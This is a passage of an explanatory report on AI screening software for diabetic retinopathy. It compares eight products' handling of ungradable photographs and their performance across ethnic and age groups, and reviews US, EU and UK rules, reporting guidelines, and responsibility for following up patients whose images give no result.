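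Several features make the results unusually trustworthy. The researchers had no commercial interest in any of the products. They ran the software on their own secure server, the companies never saw the human grades, and no company had trained its product on these photographs. They chose the sample size in advance to measure detection of the most serious disease with about equal precision in White, Black and South Asian patients. They also published each product's results by name.

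In the English programme, the AI would decide which photographs a human needs to see. The researchers therefore counted the software's answer as positive if it found disease, could not assess the image or failed for a technical reason. This rule is right when humans look at all three groups. But the main results combine the groups, so they do not show how often each product abstained.

Human graders classed 5,622 visits as ungradable. The headline sensitivities exclude these visits, but the paper also gives sensitivities that count them as cases the software should flag. Readers can estimate from the two sets of figures how many ungradable visits each product flagged.

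| Product | Referable disease flagged | Referable disease and ungradable visits flagged | Ungradable visits flagged | Other visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.8% | 96% | 39.8% |
| NEC | 98.7% | 95.9% | 84% | 69.5% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 95.8% | 92.3% | 77% | 60.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 83.0% | 65% | 44.0% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 83.5% | 56% | 25.5% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 78.5% | 56% | 24.6% |
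| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.3% | 51% | 19.1% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 75.2% | 36% | 13.5% |

MONA would have cleared about 3,600 of the visits that human graders found ungradable, or nearly two-thirds of them. The software may have read some of those photographs correctly, but there was no other examination to check it against. English rules require a slit-lamp examination for patients whose photographs are ungradable, and most of these patients would have gone home without one.

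A high figure in the "ungradable visits" column is impressive only if the product doesn't flag nearly everyone. NEC flagged 84% of the ungradable visits, but also 70% of visits by people without referable disease. EyeArt flagged 96% of the ungradable visits and 40% of visits by people without referable disease, so it seems much better at recognising a bad photograph.

Leaving out ungradable visits can also determine whether a product passes. English quality standards for human graders set warning thresholds of 85% sensitivity for referable disease and 80% specificity. Remidio was the only one of the eight products to meet both, with 87.0% and 80.9%. With ungradable visits included, its sensitivity drops to 80.3%, below the 85% threshold.

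All eight products detected at least 95% of proliferative disease, and their performance on severe disease differed little between ethnic groups. Milder disease at the macula was more of a problem, and was the main reason DRISTi detected 91.0% of referable disease in White patients but 83.9% in Black patients. Among patients without referable disease, EyeArt wrongly flagged 48% of Black patients and 36% of White patients.

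The largest differences were between age groups, and the headline figures, which exclude ungradable visits, understate them. MONA's sensitivity was 90.2% in people under 30 and 76.2% in people aged 75 or over. Including ungradable visits lowers those figures to 87.4% and 59.1%, which doubles the gap. EyeArt's sensitivity in the oldest group fell only from 97.5% to 96.8%. Human graders also did worse with older patients. In a larger set of records from two London programmes, first graders referred 99.4% of people under 30 with active proliferative disease and 91.7% of those aged 75 or over.

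When the researchers also flagged anyone whose vision was 6/12 or worse (able to read at 6 metres what a person with normal sight reads at 12), every product's sensitivity for referable disease rose, to between 87% and 99%. The share of visits needing human grading rose only slightly. People with cataracts often see poorly, so testing vision might also catch some of the patients whose cloudy photographs the software had accepted.

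The study is a limited guide to other clinics. Companies that expected poor results may have declined to take part. Every patient had pupil-widening drops, which many clinics do not use. The study treated the final human grade as correct, although nobody double-checked most of the photographs that the first grader had called healthy. Because the photographs came from an archive, the test could not show whether staff would have retaken the bad ones or what happened to the patients afterwards.

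### United States rules

The US regulation for retinal diagnostic software dates from January 2022. The version in force in August 2026, in the government's online *Title 21* (eCFR), requires manufacturers to test sensitivity and specificity across the range of results the device can give, and to measure how much the output varies with the operator and the camera. They must also provide training in taking good photographs and test whether it works. The label must list the factors that affect image quality and summarise the device's performance for each output.

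The label must also warn that "it is critical that the patient be advised to receive followup care". This is the closest the regulation comes to addressing deferral. The regulation doesn't limit the share of patients without a result, require clinics to measure that share after they install the software, or name anyone who must make sure that the patient is seen. The FDA's decision summary for IDx-DR goes further by requiring a retest or a referral, but a referral would meet that requirement even if the patient never acted on it.

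### European Union rules

Diagnostic software in the EU has to comply with medical device law, and will also have to comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, according to a European Parliament summary. The later date applies to medical devices, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced* explains.

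Under the amendments, the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, but it still applies directly to medical devices. However, the European Commission can limit the Act's requirements where device law already contains similar ones, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these limits, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Changes to device law could also alter the details, and the Commission proposed simplifying that law in December 2025.

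The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems include stating how accurate the system is, keeping logs and making human oversight possible. Logs would make it much easier for a clinic to count abstentions and retakes. But neither the Act nor device law limits how many images can be ungradable or sets a deadline for examining the patients whose images were ungradable.

### Screening policy in the UK

The UK has no law on this point either, but the UK National Screening Committee advises ministers on whether screening programmes should adopt a new test. The committee did not recommend AI grading at the time of its consultation on the subject, which ran until 3 August 2026. It planned to consider the responses before updating its position.

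The UK National Screening Committee's evidence review is stricter than the US or EU rules because it asks for evidence about the whole screening process. It found no trial showing how AI grading affects patients and no recent British study of its cost. Under the proposal the committee considered, human graders would check every photograph the AI flags and a random 10% of those it clears. The review suggests checking more than 10% at first, and reporting the AI's performance separately by screening centre, age, sex and ethnicity. It also recommends continued monitoring because companies regularly update their software.

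These recommendations cover several of the audit measures above. But if the random sample stayed at 10%, about 3,200 of the 3,600 ungradable visits that MONA cleared would still have gone without human review.

A separate British specification from 2025 lists what an AI product must achieve before England adopts it. Its only requirement for ungradable images is that the product's specificity for them should improve the service, and it gives no number for this.

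### Reporting standards

Under STARD, the general reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic tests, researchers should explain how they handled indeterminate results and missing data. An ungradable image is one or the other, so a paper that leaves out such images without saying so does not follow STARD.

A version of the STARD reporting guideline for AI studies appeared in September 2025. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) describes it as a minimum set of criteria for reporting such studies. Authors following *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* should also explain how the test fits into the clinic's workflow. For screening software, a good explanation would include what staff do when the software gives no result.

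DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers early studies in which clinicians use an AI system with real patients. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers who follow it report how they handled missing or low-quality input data.

These guidelines would prevent much of the confusion if everyone followed them, but they are recommendations, as the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* makes clear. An explanation is also enough to comply, so a paper can state that it excluded all ungradable images and never report the sensitivity with those patients included.

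### Who is responsible for a patient who is never seen?

The manufacturer is responsible for the image-quality check, the training materials and the warnings on the label. But when the software returns no result, the clinic has to decide what to do next. The software has worked as the manufacturer said it would, and there is no wrong diagnosis to complain about.

In the English programme, a senior grader reviews patients with ungradable photographs and confirms the referral. The patient then has a slit-lamp examination. NHS England revised its measures of referral times in October 2024. It planned to set the thresholds once it had enough data, which it expected by the third quarter of 2026, according to The Ophthalmologist's *Keeping an eye on diabetes*.

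An American primary care office may have nothing comparable. The doctor advises the patient to see an eye specialist, but the US device rule doesn't require anyone to check whether the patient went. The specialist may not know about the patient until someone makes an appointment. Courts might still hold the doctor responsible under the ordinary duties of medical care, but a lawsuit after a patient has lost their sight is a poor substitute for calling a month after the photograph to check on the referral.

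The clinic that took the photograph is best placed to call the patient, because it has their contact details and knows there was no result. It should name one person to keep the list of deferred patients, and set a deadline for each patient to have a diagnosis or a documented refusal. If the clinic screens on behalf of another organisation, such as an insurer or a hospital, the two should agree in the contract, before screening starts, who will do this.
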